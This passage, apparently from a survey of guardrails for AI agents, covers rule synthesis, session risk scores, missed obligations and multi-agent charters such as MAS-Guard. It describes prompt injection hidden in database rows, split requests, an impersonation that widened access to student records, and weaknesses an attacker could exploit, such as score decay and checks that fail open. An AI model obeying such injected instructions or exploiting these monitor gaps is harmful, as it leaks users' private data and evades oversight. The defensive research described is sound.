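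Somebody has to write the rules, and Mondl and colleagues automate this with language models:

1. One model writes Cedar rules from the policy, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools.
2. Cedar's own software checks the rules for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
3. Another model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.
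4. The first model revises the rules in response to both checks.

Only the third step concerns meaning, and it depends on a model's judgement. If the first model wrote the bank's $50 limit as $500, the rule would still be valid Cedar, and the policy engine would enforce the wrong limit every time.

Wang and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's o1 can write rules for AgentSpec. They gave it some examples from each test and tried its rules on the remaining cases. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, they caught 71% of the hazards, and 96% of their flags were correct. The model's rules are useful as a first draft, but a person who knows the policy should review them.

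### Actions whose danger depends on meaning

Exact rules work less well when an agent writes free-form commands. Yang tested this with a newer version of AgentTrust, which already had 170 hand-written rules. Yang added rules for cloud systems and software deployment, developing them on one set of actions and testing them on a separate set of 189. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the test actions. The last column shows the results for a language model acting as judge.

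| Actions | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 189 | 48 | 56 | 85 |
| Databases | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| System monitoring | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Software packages | 50 | 50 | 80 |

The new rules helped where a fixed piece of text reveals the danger. For cloud accounts and secrets, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%. The rules did not help in the three categories where the verdict depends on what the action means. For example, an agent may use the same program to send performance figures to a monitoring service or stolen passwords to an attacker. A thief and an engineer fixing a fault may even type the same command to read a stored password.

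Yang concludes that the limit is structural, so more rules cannot overcome it. When the same command is safe in one case and unsafe in another, no check that receives only the command can tell the two cases apart, even if the check is a language model. The judge therefore needs context such as the user's request. The experiment is weaker evidence for the wider claim, because one person wrote the rules and the categories averaged only 24 actions each. Code could also settle some of these cases if it had facts beyond the command's text. A list of approved packages would stop an agent from installing a misspelled imitation, and a database account without export rights could not send out a whole table.

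The result is therefore compatible with the 74% that Hong and colleagues found. Their agents mostly chose from a small set of tools with defined arguments, while Yang's test included free-form commands. A bank can make its agent more like Hong's by giving it a refund tool instead of direct access to the database.

Combining rules with a judge works best when the judge's role is limited. On 630 actions of the kind AgentTrust's rules were written for, the rules alone missed 6.1% of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless ones. When Yang let Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a verdict stricter, but only if the model was confident, misses fell to 0.9% and false alarms did not increase. In the earlier version, a judge reviewed every action that the rules did not block and the system always used the stricter verdict, which raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%.

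The judge's limited role lowered accuracy on the 189 unfamiliar actions. The rules wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones and the judge could not overrule them, so the combination was correct about 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the best judge alone. Yang recommends giving the judge priority over the rules on unfamiliar traffic, but a live system would first have to detect that its traffic had changed.

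*PolicyGuide* (2026) instead uses a model to judge whether the agent has met the policy's conditions for using a tool that changes data. Fixed code keeps the tool locked until the model approves. The code enforces this rule exactly, but the model can still misjudge whether the conditions have been met.

### Assigning each norm to a layer

Some requirements do not belong in a check on actions at all. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for deciding where each one should go:

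1. Extract the objective from a standard or a company policy.
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven parts: who acts, the action, what it affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible.
3. Judge whether software can enforce it while the agent runs.
4. Assign it to one or more layers.
5. Specify the evidence and the owner.

For the bank's refunds, the actor is the customer-service agent, and the action is a refund, which affects a customer's payment. The precondition is that the charge is a duplicate and the amount is at most $50. If both are true, the decision is to allow the refund. The evidence is a record of the decision, and the owner might be the head of payments.

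The third step favours a check at run time when the facts are available before the action, the rule is crisp, and the harm would be hard to undo. Koch's four layers are the governance objectives themselves, the design of the system, checks at run time, and later assurance such as audits. The worked example is an agent that buys supplies for a company:

| Requirement | Suitable for a run-time check? | Where to implement it |
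|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved vendors | Yes | Limit the vendor directory, and check the vendor before each order |
| Get human approval above €5,000 | Yes | Hold the purchase at run time |
| Access only the systems needed for purchasing | Mostly | Limit the agent's credentials, and check each call |
| Rank suppliers fairly and explainably | No | Design the ranking carefully, audit it and have people review exceptions |

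The fairness requirement fails the third step because no exact rule captures it. A bank could turn "treat customers fairly" into an enforceable limit on refunds per customer, but that limit would not express what the bank meant. The vendor example also shows that design can make run-time checks easier, because an agent with access only to purchasing tools can take fewer kinds of action. The tools each agent should have depend on its role.

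Koch argues for the method but does not test it, so there is no evidence yet that different teams would assign the same requirement to the same layer. In practice, the method is useful mainly because it makes a team name an owner and check whether the necessary facts will be available.

### When a perfect guard is possible

For some policies, it is impossible to build a guard that never makes a mistake. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, technical report, November 2026) proves that, for a language model that can output any finite string of characters, a perfect computable guard exists exactly when violation of the policy is decidable. A perfect guard never passes a forbidden output and never stops a permissible one.

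A guard is computable if it is an algorithm that always reaches a verdict. Violation of a policy is decidable if some algorithm correctly determines, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

One direction of the proof is simple: if such an algorithm exists, the developer can use it as the guard. For the other direction, suppose a perfect guard exists, and that it considers both the prompt and the output. To find out whether the policy forbids a string w:

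1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it outputs w. The search must end, because the model can output any string.
2. Give the guard w and the prompt that produced it.
3. Take the guard's verdict, which is correct because the guard is perfect.

This procedure decides the policy, so only a decidable policy can have a perfect guard. For an undecidable policy, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a developer could make it perfect by adding a list of corrections.

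A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable because a program can search any text for them, but a ban on programs that would ever delete the bank's ledger is undecidable. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation, then deletes the ledger if M finishes. A perfect guard could determine whether the new program ever deletes the ledger, and therefore whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

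The theorem implies nothing about how often a guard makes mistakes in practice, because it counts strings, and nearly all of the infinitely many strings may never occur. Suppose 99.9% of the agent's replies come from a known list. The bank could pass the permissible replies on the list and block everything else. This guard would never pass a forbidden reply and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of replies. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any policy and any error rate above zero, although no general method can construct one for an undecidable policy.

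Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, if only as an impossibly long list. But a low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker who looks for the rare outputs that the guard gets wrong.

No algorithm can tell from the text of every program whether it will delete the ledger, but checking actions can avoid part of this problem. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one only has to recognise whether the next action is a deletion. It can then prevent every deletion without stopping any program that doesn't attempt one. This works only when the policy forbids the action itself. If the agent is about to email a script to a customer, and the policy forbids scripts that would do harm when run, the monitor has to judge from the script's text what it would do, which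 is the original problem.

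## Tracking risk across turns and steps

An agent can follow the rule for each action and still violate the bank's policy. Suppose the bank keeps its $50 limit on refunds without approval and adds a daily limit of $100 per customer. If a customer reports three duplicate charges of $40, each refund is within the $50 limit, but together they total $120 and exceed the daily limit.

| Refund | Amount | Within the $50 limit? | Total for the day | Within the $100 limit? |
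|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $40 | Yes | $40 | Yes |
| Second | $40 | Yes | $80 | Yes |
| Third | $40 | Yes | $120 | No |

A rule that checks only the amount of each refund lets all three through. To enforce the daily limit, the rule has to add each new refund to the day's total and hold the third one for approval. The total should come from the ledger, because the customer could open a new chat for each charge. The software must also approve a refund and update the total in one operation. Otherwise, two refunds that arrive at once could each appear to be within the limit.

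### Compositional policy violations

In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) define such a violation as a run in which every step satisfies its own policy but the workflow as a whole does not. They argue that more accurate checks on individual steps cannot help, because no single step contains the evidence. They describe four types of violation and illustrate three with examples from an insurer whose agents prepare applications for human underwriters.

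| Type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Three purchases of $90 each pass a $100 limit but exceed a daily limit of $250 | Add a check on the total |
| Threshold laundering | A check passes past losses of $210,000 against a $250,000 limit, and a later document adds $75,000 | Repeat the check on the final figure |
| Authority creep | An application has four exceptions, and three are enough for escalation. Three separate steps each remove one, so the final count is one | Trace the count back to the original evidence |
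| Context collapse | Successive summaries drop four of five important facts before the underwriter reads the file | Decide again from the original application |

Authority creep depends on judgement calls, such as dismissing a discrepancy as too small to matter, rather than on corrections such as deleting an exact duplicate. Several of these calls can together determine whether a manager ever receives the case. In context collapse, accurate summaries can still mislead. One gives the right dollar figure but shortens "a loss under investigation" to "a loss".

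The proposed detector works in four stages:

1. It collects events such as tool calls, approvals and handoffs, and converts them into one ordered format with links to the original records.
2. It rebuilds the state of the case from those records and looks up the policy.
3. It evaluates the policy for each step and the policy for the whole workflow.
4. It looks for runs in which the steps passed but the workflow failed, and classifies the violation.

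The detector never gives a verdict on part of the history if the policy depends on all of it. It also recomputes every quantity from the original records instead of using a figure from an earlier step. For the insurer's losses, it would add up the claims in both documents, get $285,000 and find that the earlier check had covered only $210,000. It has to do this before the insurer issues the quote, because afterwards it can only report the mistake.

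Kurady and colleagues do not report any test of the detector, and the figures in their examples are illustrative, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown. If the records are right, it should work well on cumulative sums and threshold laundering, because detecting them takes only addition and a comparison. Even in these cases, it could count the same loss twice under two claim numbers, or miss a total that one customer has spread over several accounts.

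The other two types are harder. A person or a language model has to judge whether a discrepancy matters, and a model similar to the one in the pipeline may repeat that model's mistake. If an earlier step deleted the evidence, nothing can restore it. Deciding again from the original application also takes nearly as much work as the decision that the insurer wanted to automate.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

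A conversation has no ledger to add up. Someone who wants to find a particular person might ask an assistant for her employer, then her town, then her working hours, and each answer could look harmless. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA), which computes a new score for the whole session after every turn. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The score combines three signals:

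- Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. The software converts a summary of each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists.
- Accumulation measures how much the model has disclosed about each person or organisation. Each detail adds a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The software multiplies the sum by the square of the share of details disclosed, then divides by the maximum possible. For one person with six equally sensitive details, disclosing three gives 0.125 and disclosing all six gives 1.
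- Compliance measures whether the model is refusing less often. The software fits a straight line to the refusals in the last six turns and reverses the sign of its slope.

After scaling drift and compliance to lie between 0 and 1, the default formula is

CRA(t) = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

If the three signals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.105 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.295. If they later rise to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the score becomes 0.505, which exceeds the suggested warning level of 0.45. A steady refusal rate gives a compliance signal of 0.5, so it still adds 0.10 to the score.

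The existing filter still checks each turn, and the application can also intervene based on the session score. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the application first ask for clarification, then require confirmation or another login, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only if the risk persists.

They also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to replace the fixed formula. It updates a running memory h from the previous turn's memory and the new inputs x, then converts the memory into a probability:

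h(t) = GRU(x(t), h(t−1)), and risk(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b)

GRU is a standard network for sequences, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are learned. The inputs are the three signals plus the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly disclosed names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the existing filter's score. The filter therefore contributes to the session score as well as giving its own verdict on each turn.

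### How well the session score works

The main test set has 1,200 synthetic sessions of eight turns. Half build up to something harmful, and half are harmless sessions on matching topics. A second version has the same structure, but GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates. A third test combines 750 human-written attacks with 222 ordinary chats. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

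| Scorer | Synthetic | Reworded | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |

The fixed formula is close to useless as a detector. Harmless chats often change topic, which raises drift, and the harmless synthetic sessions about Marie Curie and Alan Turing contained more names and places than the attacks. CRA-Net does much better, although its lower score on the reworded test suggests it had partly learned the original wording. It also struggles with unfamiliar attacks. When the team trained the third scorer on four types of attack and tested it on a fifth, it averaged 0.647. On prohibited requests split into innocent-looking parts, it scored only 0.259.

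CRA-Net's results on attacks by people look better, but the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so the network may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. It also caught only 21% of these attacks at the threshold chosen on synthetic sessions.

A simpler alternative is to give a good guard model the whole conversation. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on human-written attacks, but Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695. Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net where speed matters or where an operator needs to know which signal rose. The speed advantage is doubtful in short conversations, because computing the signals took 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

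The false positive results need even more caution. The third scorer flagged all 1,000 public chats from the ShareGPT collection at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The team chose the second threshold using those same chats, which partly explains the zero. The paper also reports that recall on synthetic attacks rose from 90% to 100% between the two thresholds. Raising a threshold on the same scores cannot increase recall, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different run.

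Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the false-positive rate on public chats and have not validated it on companies' customer logs. The rate could be very different for a bank, whose agent routinely mentions names and account numbers, which raises the accumulation signal in ordinary conversations.

### Duties left undone

Sometimes an agent violates a policy by failing to act. Suppose the bank requires its agent to freeze a card whenever a customer reports it stolen. The agent apologises, refunds a payment and closes the conversation without freezing the card. Each action is permitted, and no rule about freezing cards runs because the agent never tried to freeze one.

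*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a required but missing safety action an unfulfilled obligation. In one of its examples, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a website's login and stopped when the tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions. An old login could therefore keep working after it should have ended. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites the paper's finding that off-the-shelf models achieve at most 49% recall on such omissions in coding and terminal work.

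They built their test in three steps:

1. They ran agents based on four language models on 1,000 tasks, which involved fixing bugs, adding features and working in a terminal. This produced 5,684 usable runs.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol selected runs with possible omissions and listed what was missing. The team then repeated the same tasks until it had matching runs with nothing missing.
3. Two experienced software engineers independently reviewed 360 candidates. They agreed on the full list of omissions in 82% of cases, discussed the rest and discarded the ambiguous ones.

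The final test has 339 runs in total, including 120 with omissions and 120 without. Each model received the task and the entire run, and had to list what was missing. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Omissions found | Runs with omissions flagged | Complete runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 63.3% | 4.2% |
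| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 5.6% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

The 49% is the best result among 14 existing models, but a guard can do better. ObligationGuard, which Feng and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic runs, reached 57.5%, and a larger model with the same training reached 62.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 would also be better at holding unfinished work for review than the 49% suggests, since it flagged 93% of the runs with omissions, though sometimes for the wrong reason. It would be much less reliable at telling the agent everything it still had to do.

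Omissions were harder to find when they arose early in a run or when a run had several. Across five models, recall averaged 43% when at most four actions followed the point where the first omission arose, and 25% when more than sixteen did. Average recall also fell from 58% for runs with one omission to 24% for runs with five.

The answer key may contain errors. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted it and also judged whether the models' answers matched it, yet found fewer than half of the listed omissions when it took the test. The engineers' corrections may explain part of that gap, but otherwise the model's lists must vary a good deal between prompts or between attempts.

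Finding omissions can still improve an agent's work. On 186 coding tasks, ObligationGuard gave advice when the agent first tried to stop, which raised the share of tasks completed securely from 6.5% to 15.1%.

The bank can avoid some of this difficulty by recording duties as they arise. When a customer reports a stolen card, the software adds "freeze the card" to a list, and the agent cannot close the conversation until that item is complete or an employee waives it. Code can enforce this exactly if the report comes through a form, but a model has to recognise a report made in free text.

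The list should also be stored outside the conversation, because long-running agents often replace older text with a summary. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. A duty is useful only if the software can tell whether someone has already carried it out. In another study they cite, monitors with generic duties flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

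### When to forget

Keeping history takes storage and processing time. Shah and Kathrotia estimate about half a megabyte of audit records for a run with a thousand data transfers, or half a terabyte a day for a million such runs. This excludes the original documents and screenshots, which the insurer would need to recompute its losses. CRA's reference software takes 73 milliseconds per turn to compute the signals in an eight-turn session and 1,743 in a 128-turn session, because it reprocesses the growing conversation each time.

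A risk score can also build up over a long, innocent session. Suppose the score starts at zero, each slightly unusual turn adds 0.1, and the threshold is 1. Without decay, an innocent customer reaches the threshold after ten such turns. If the score shrinks to 80% at each turn before anything is added, it can never exceed 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

But decay also helps a patient attacker. An attacker who adds 0.1 per turn also stays below 0.5, and one whose score has reached 0.9 can lower it to 0.29 with five turns of small talk. Mishra and colleagues suggest letting old details count for less, but they warn that a system with a short memory could miss a person mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45. They also suggest clearing a warning only after the risk has stayed low for some time, and treating repeated scores just under the threshold as a warning sign. They did not test how these choices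 affect errors.

Whether a number should decay depends on what it measures. Suspicion based on tone or a change of topic can reasonably fade, because these are weak evidence of what the user wants. The refund total should reset only at the end of the day, since the policy sets a daily limit. A disclosed address stays disclosed no matter how long the user talks about something else, and the duty to freeze a card lasts until someone freezes it or waives the duty.

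Opening a new chat should not clear the refund total or the duty either, so the bank has to attach both to the customer rather than to the session. Carrying over suspicion is riskier, because if two people share a login, one person's odd questions could lead the bank to challenge the other's ordinary refund.

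## Policies for agents with different roles

So far the bank's customer-service agent has worked alone. Many systems divide work among several agents. Each agent's role defines its task, the tools it may use and whom it may contact. A planner, also called an orchestrator, splits the request into parts and passes them to the other agents.

Suppose a manager asks for the average salary in each department to be emailed to an outside auditor. The planner has to instruct the other agents but doesn't need to open the database. The database agent has to read salary records but should never contact anyone outside the company. The email agent has to contact the auditor but needs only the averages.

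One policy for all three agents would be either too loose or too strict. If it permits everything any of them needs, an attacker who takes over the email agent can also query salaries. If it permits only what all three need, no agent can read the database or send the email.

OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) recommends a central policy for rules that apply to every agent, such as blocking prompt injection, and separate checks on each agent for rules specific to its field. Its example is an assistant for a private-equity firm, in which a front-desk agent passes questions to three specialists. The example shows that a role's description may not match its permissions. According to its instructions, the portfolio specialist can retrieve company metrics, but the code gives all three tools to the front-desk agent and none to the specialists.

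### Events and local experts

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for systems of this kind, with a similar request as its example. An orchestrator asks a database agent for department-level statistics, then asks a notification agent to email a summary to the recipient the user named. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to disclose private records or notify someone else.

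MAS-Guard describes everything that passes between users, agents and tools as an event with five parts:

e = (τ, s, r, x, c)

Here τ is the type of event, s the sender, r the receiver, x the content and c the context. When the database returns its rows, the type is "tool result", the sender is the database and the receiver is the database agent. The content is the rows, including the attacker's instruction, and the context can include the user's request. MAS-Guard uses the event, the earlier events and the policies to decide whether there is a violation and how to respond.

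Inside each agent, the event's type determines which "local experts" run:

| Local expert | Runs on | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt injection | Messages from the user | Block |
| Tool-result prompt injection | Results from tools | Block |
| Unintended tool call | Tool calls, unless all are marked read-only | Ask for confirmation |

Each expert is a separate prompt to Gemma 4, regardless of which model runs the agent. Choosing experts by event type saves model calls, since a database query marked read-only needs no expert. An expert still checks calls to tools that have no marking.

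In the example, the second expert should block the rows before the database agent reads the hidden instruction. If that expert fails, the notification agent may try to email the statistics to the attacker. The third expert would probably allow the email, because it checks whether the user wanted this kind of action, and the user did ask for an email. It does not check whether the recipient is authorised.

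### Charters and the control plane

The choice of recipient falls under the notification agent's charter, which is a written contract for a role. Kachuee and colleagues give a simplified version:

- **Objective:** send notifications that an authorised user requested, to the recipient named in the request.
- **Messages:** accept only plain text or JSON, a format for structured data. Refuse unapproved recipients and data that the notification doesn't need.
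- **Capabilities:** use the internet, but do not run code, control a computer, keep a lasting memory or broadcast to other agents.

The system's owner writes the charter. The software stores it outside the agent, so an attacker can't change the agent's contract by changing the agent's description of itself. Several agents with the same role can share a charter.

The control plane is the component that links charters to running agents, lists the permitted routes between them and sets the response to each violation. When the orchestrator sends a message to the notification agent, the control plane works in four steps:

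1. It looks up both agents' charters.
2. It checks the route. A ban overrides a permission, and a default covers unlisted routes. A direct message from the database agent to the email service would fail here.
3. It compares the message with the sender's rules for output and the receiver's rules for input. Code checks the format and capabilities, while a language model judges topics such as an unapproved recipient.
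4. It combines the findings and applies the strictest response.

MAS-Guard uses the "most restrictive verdict wins" rule described earlier, with verdicts ordered from strictest to least strict as block, confirm, reflect and allow. "Confirm" holds the event until the user approves it. "Reflect" lets the event continue but sends the agent feedback so that it can correct itself.

A deployment can set a deadline for the checks. If they miss it, the current version records the time-out and fails open.

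### Results on six benchmarks

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four with several agents and two with a single agent. Together the benchmarks contain 6,615 attacks and 1,850 ordinary tasks. The attacks include corrupted messages between agents, leaks of private data, malicious tools and decoy problems that make a model do unnecessary reasoning. In the table, utility is the average score on ordinary tasks.

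| Agent model | Attack success, unguarded | Attack success, MAS-Guard | Utility, unguarded | Utility, MAS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.1% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30.6% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 30.9% | 8.8% | 59.0% | 58.4% |

The team also required a guarded agent's utility score to be no lower than the bottom of the unguarded agent's 95% confidence interval. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the interval was 50.0% plus or minus 2.1 points, so the minimum was 47.9%, and MAS-Guard passed. This criterion is easier to meet with fewer tasks because the interval is wider. One benchmark had only 99 ordinary tasks, so a guarded agent could have scored almost nine points lower there and still passed.

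OmniLeak is the benchmark closest to the emailed summary and has the same three agents. The team rebuilt it from a published description because the original code was unavailable. MAS-Guard cut Grok 4.3's exposure of private data from 16.3% to 0.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra exposed only 0.1% without any guardrail, which left almost nothing to prevent. Its utility fell from 65.2% to 61.6% with MAS-Guard, though the drop is within the margin of error. Developers should measure their own agent's failures before adding a guardrail.

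MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success of the nine guardrails tested. With GPT-5.6 Terra, FIDES came second, at 8.2%. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes FIDES as a system that labels data by confidentiality and integrity and enforces the labels while the agent runs. In Kachuee and colleagues' version, the planner receives only a reference to untrusted text, which it can pass to a tool. When necessary, a separate model without tools reads the text, and it can return only a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, to the planner.

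With this isolation, FIDES allowed no leaks on AgentLeak, a test of privacy between agents, while MAS-Guard allowed 5.0%. But FIDES stopped few attacks that involved malicious tools, and its overall utility of 43.3% failed the criterion. Its accuracy on questions that required retrieved documents fell from 81% to 49%, probably because the planner could not read them.

ToolSafe, a guard model that specialises in tool calls, also blocked too much. On the malicious-tool benchmark, it let through only 4.3% of attacks, compared with 13.2% for MAS-Guard. Overall, however, the attack success rate was 10.6% and utility was 40.5%. In one case, it blocked a notification the user had authorised.

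MAS-Guard had charters written for most of the benchmarks, while ToolSafe ran with its released model and standard threshold. Some of MAS-Guard's lead may therefore come from extra information about each task rather than from its design.

### Where the protection came from

The team also switched on the parts of MAS-Guard separately, using GPT-5.6 Terra. Deterministic checks use code to check routes, formats and capabilities, while semantic checks use a language model to compare messages with the charters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two columns are weighted averages, calculated from each benchmark's results and its number of attacks.

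| Checks switched on | All attacks | Single-agent benchmarks | Multi-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 38.1 | 14.0 |
| Deterministic | 26.4 | 37.4 | 13.3 |
| Semantic | 21.7 | 35.3 | 5.5 |
| Local experts | 7.8 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Local experts and semantic | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| All | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

On the multi-agent benchmarks, the semantic checks alone stopped far more attacks than the local experts alone. In the overall figures, the local experts appear to have provided nearly all the protection, but more than half the attacks came from the two single-agent benchmarks, where roles hardly matter. In the larger of these two, the charter contained no restrictions that could have stopped an attack.

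Protecting single agents accounts for about four fifths of the fall from 27.1% to 4.8%, so the fall is mostly evidence about that protection. The case for role charters depends on the last column, where adding semantic checks to the local experts halved the remaining attacks.

In one recorded case, an attacker posing as an e-learning director turned a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The local experts allowed the request, and it also passed the format and capability checks, because the agent was allowed to use the tool. The semantic check blocked it because the task did not justify access to the other students' records.

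The deterministic checks added little because most attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and available tools. These checks can still enforce a ban on a route with little computation, but the benchmarks rarely tested such bans.

The semantic checks' performance elsewhere would depend on the charters. For AgentLeak, software filled in each charter with the fields that the test case listed as allowed and forbidden. On another benchmark, the charter banned the same kinds of disclosure and tampering that the attacks attempted. The results show that a guard can enforce a well-informed charter, but a real owner would often know less about which fields a task needs and what attackers will try.

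### Agents that the guard cannot observe

Kachuee and colleagues distinguish instrumentable agents from opaque ones. An agent is instrumentable if the software that runs it lets a guardrail inspect and stop its actions. The guardrail doesn't need access to the model's weights or hidden reasoning. An opaque agent, such as another company's service, only accepts requests and returns replies.

If the company rents its notification agent from an outside supplier, MAS-Guard can check the request and the reply, but not what happens in between. The agent could follow a hidden instruction, or copy the data elsewhere, without any sign of this in its reply. Even if the reply does reveal the problem, the agent may already have sent the email. The company should therefore give the agent only the department averages.

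None of the experiments isolates the effect of opaque agents. The run with only semantic checks comes closest, because it had no local experts. But the guardrail could still inspect some traffic between agents and tools, which an outside supplier's agent would hide.

MAS-Guard also needs the orchestration layer, the software that carries messages between agents, to be observable and trustworthy. If an attacker controls this layer, or if two agents can communicate through a shared file that it doesn't monitor, the checks may never run. Tools must also be marked correctly, because a sending tool wrongly marked as read-only would skip the check for unintended calls.

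The team has not published the exact prompts for the local experts, because attackers could use them to find ways around the checks. It is considering giving qualified researchers access. For now, outsiders cannot reproduce the 7.8% result or test attacks on the same prompts.

### Following a value from agent to agent

Compositional violations, in which each step is permitted but the whole is not, can also span several agents. In an example from *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it into a budget report and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. The sales agent may have no indication that the report contains payroll data.

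OpenAgentFlow deals with this by recording provenance, meaning where each value came from:

1. Every agent's proposed action goes to one shared enforcement point, which converts it to a common format. This works for taps on a screen as well as tool calls.
2. When a screen or a tool result contains a sensitive value, the software stores the value, its kind and its source.
3. When any agent later tries to write or send something, the software looks for stored values in it.
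4. If it finds one, it applies the rule for that source and destination. For example, a phone number from the contacts list may not go into a calendar entry.

The software relies on its own observations, so an agent can't clear a payroll figure by claiming it is public. It also tracks values rather than agents, so an agent that has read the contacts list can still write an agenda in the calendar, as long as the agenda contains no stored phone number or email address.

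Explicit rules and value matching run first and take less than half a millisecond even in slow cases. Language models assess the actions these checks leave unresolved.

Chen and colleagues built a test of 300 actions, and OpenAgentFlow judged 282 (94%) correctly. Its accuracy was this high because only 20 of the cases were designed to defeat value matching. It judged all 280 ordinary and borderline cases correctly, but only 2 of those 20. It missed eight of the ten disguised values and blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers.

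AgentSpec, the rule language described earlier, blocked none of the 172 violations when it received only the current action. With the session's history, it judged 279 of the 300 actions correctly, almost as many as OpenAgentFlow. Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from a shared history rather than from detailed records of each value's source. On a second set of 200 threats, the gap between the two systems was larger, and AgentSpec wrongly blocked 23% of harmless actions, compared with 6% for OpenAgentFlow.

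OpenAgentFlow also scored 97.6% on 1,220 actions from a public benchmark. This is good evidence for its combination of rules and language models, but the benchmark involved little value matching.

A more basic weakness of value matching is that it detects only copied values. If the finance agent adds up the salaries, the total is a new number that matches nothing in the store. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes copied content from implicit influence, where a source affects what an agent does without its text reappearing. Its tool, NeuroTaint, traces both and achieved an F1 of 0.928 on its own benchmark, against 0.522 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint analyses a run only after it ends, so it can detect a leak but can't stop the email from being sent.

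Another approach is to track which events depend on which. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, whose rules can follow such dependencies through any number of steps and across agents. A rule against outside emails that depend on payroll data could block the salary total as well as the individual salaries. It could also block the department averages the manager asked for, since they depend on the same records, so the owner would need to add an exception for approved averages.

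### Who writes and maintains the charters

Developers write most of the policies that code enforces. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 14 policy layers in commercial products and found that 11 were fixed before deployment. Users' policies were mostly plain-language instructions, which the agent itself had to follow. The fixed policies are reliable, but they become outdated as agents gain new tools.

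For MAS-Guard's experiments, an AI coding agent drafted the charters from each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases:

1. It listed every user, agent and tool involved.
2. It grouped those with the same role under one charter.
3. It listed the routes between them and chose a default for the rest.
4. It wrote each role's objective, message formats, banned topics and capabilities.
5. It attached the checks.

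Kachuee and colleagues fixed the charters before the final tests. They add that in a real deployment the developers must review and maintain the charters, because someone has to decide what counts as legitimate work.

Charters drafted by a model are often too loose. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model asked to write rules directly might turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The generated policies omitted the ownership condition in 60% of cases where access depended on ownership, and omitted the status condition in 44% of cases where it depended on a record's status. In the salary example, the same mistake would turn "the recipient named in the request" into "any auditor".

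Loose rules are hard to notice because work continues as normal. Approval rules, for example, can be too loose. According to an industry analysis cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), requiring a second agent's approval achieves little if agents can route approvals through one another. The email agent's charter should therefore specify who may approve a message as well as who may receive it.

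Failures caused by strict charters are usually visible, but not always. In one of MAS-Guard's tests, a semantic check blocked a request for a document as excessive, although it contained only authorised fields. Another guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, blocked the message that carried the database results to the notification agent. The email still went out, but with a notice that the data was unavailable, so a log that counted only sent emails would have recorded a success.
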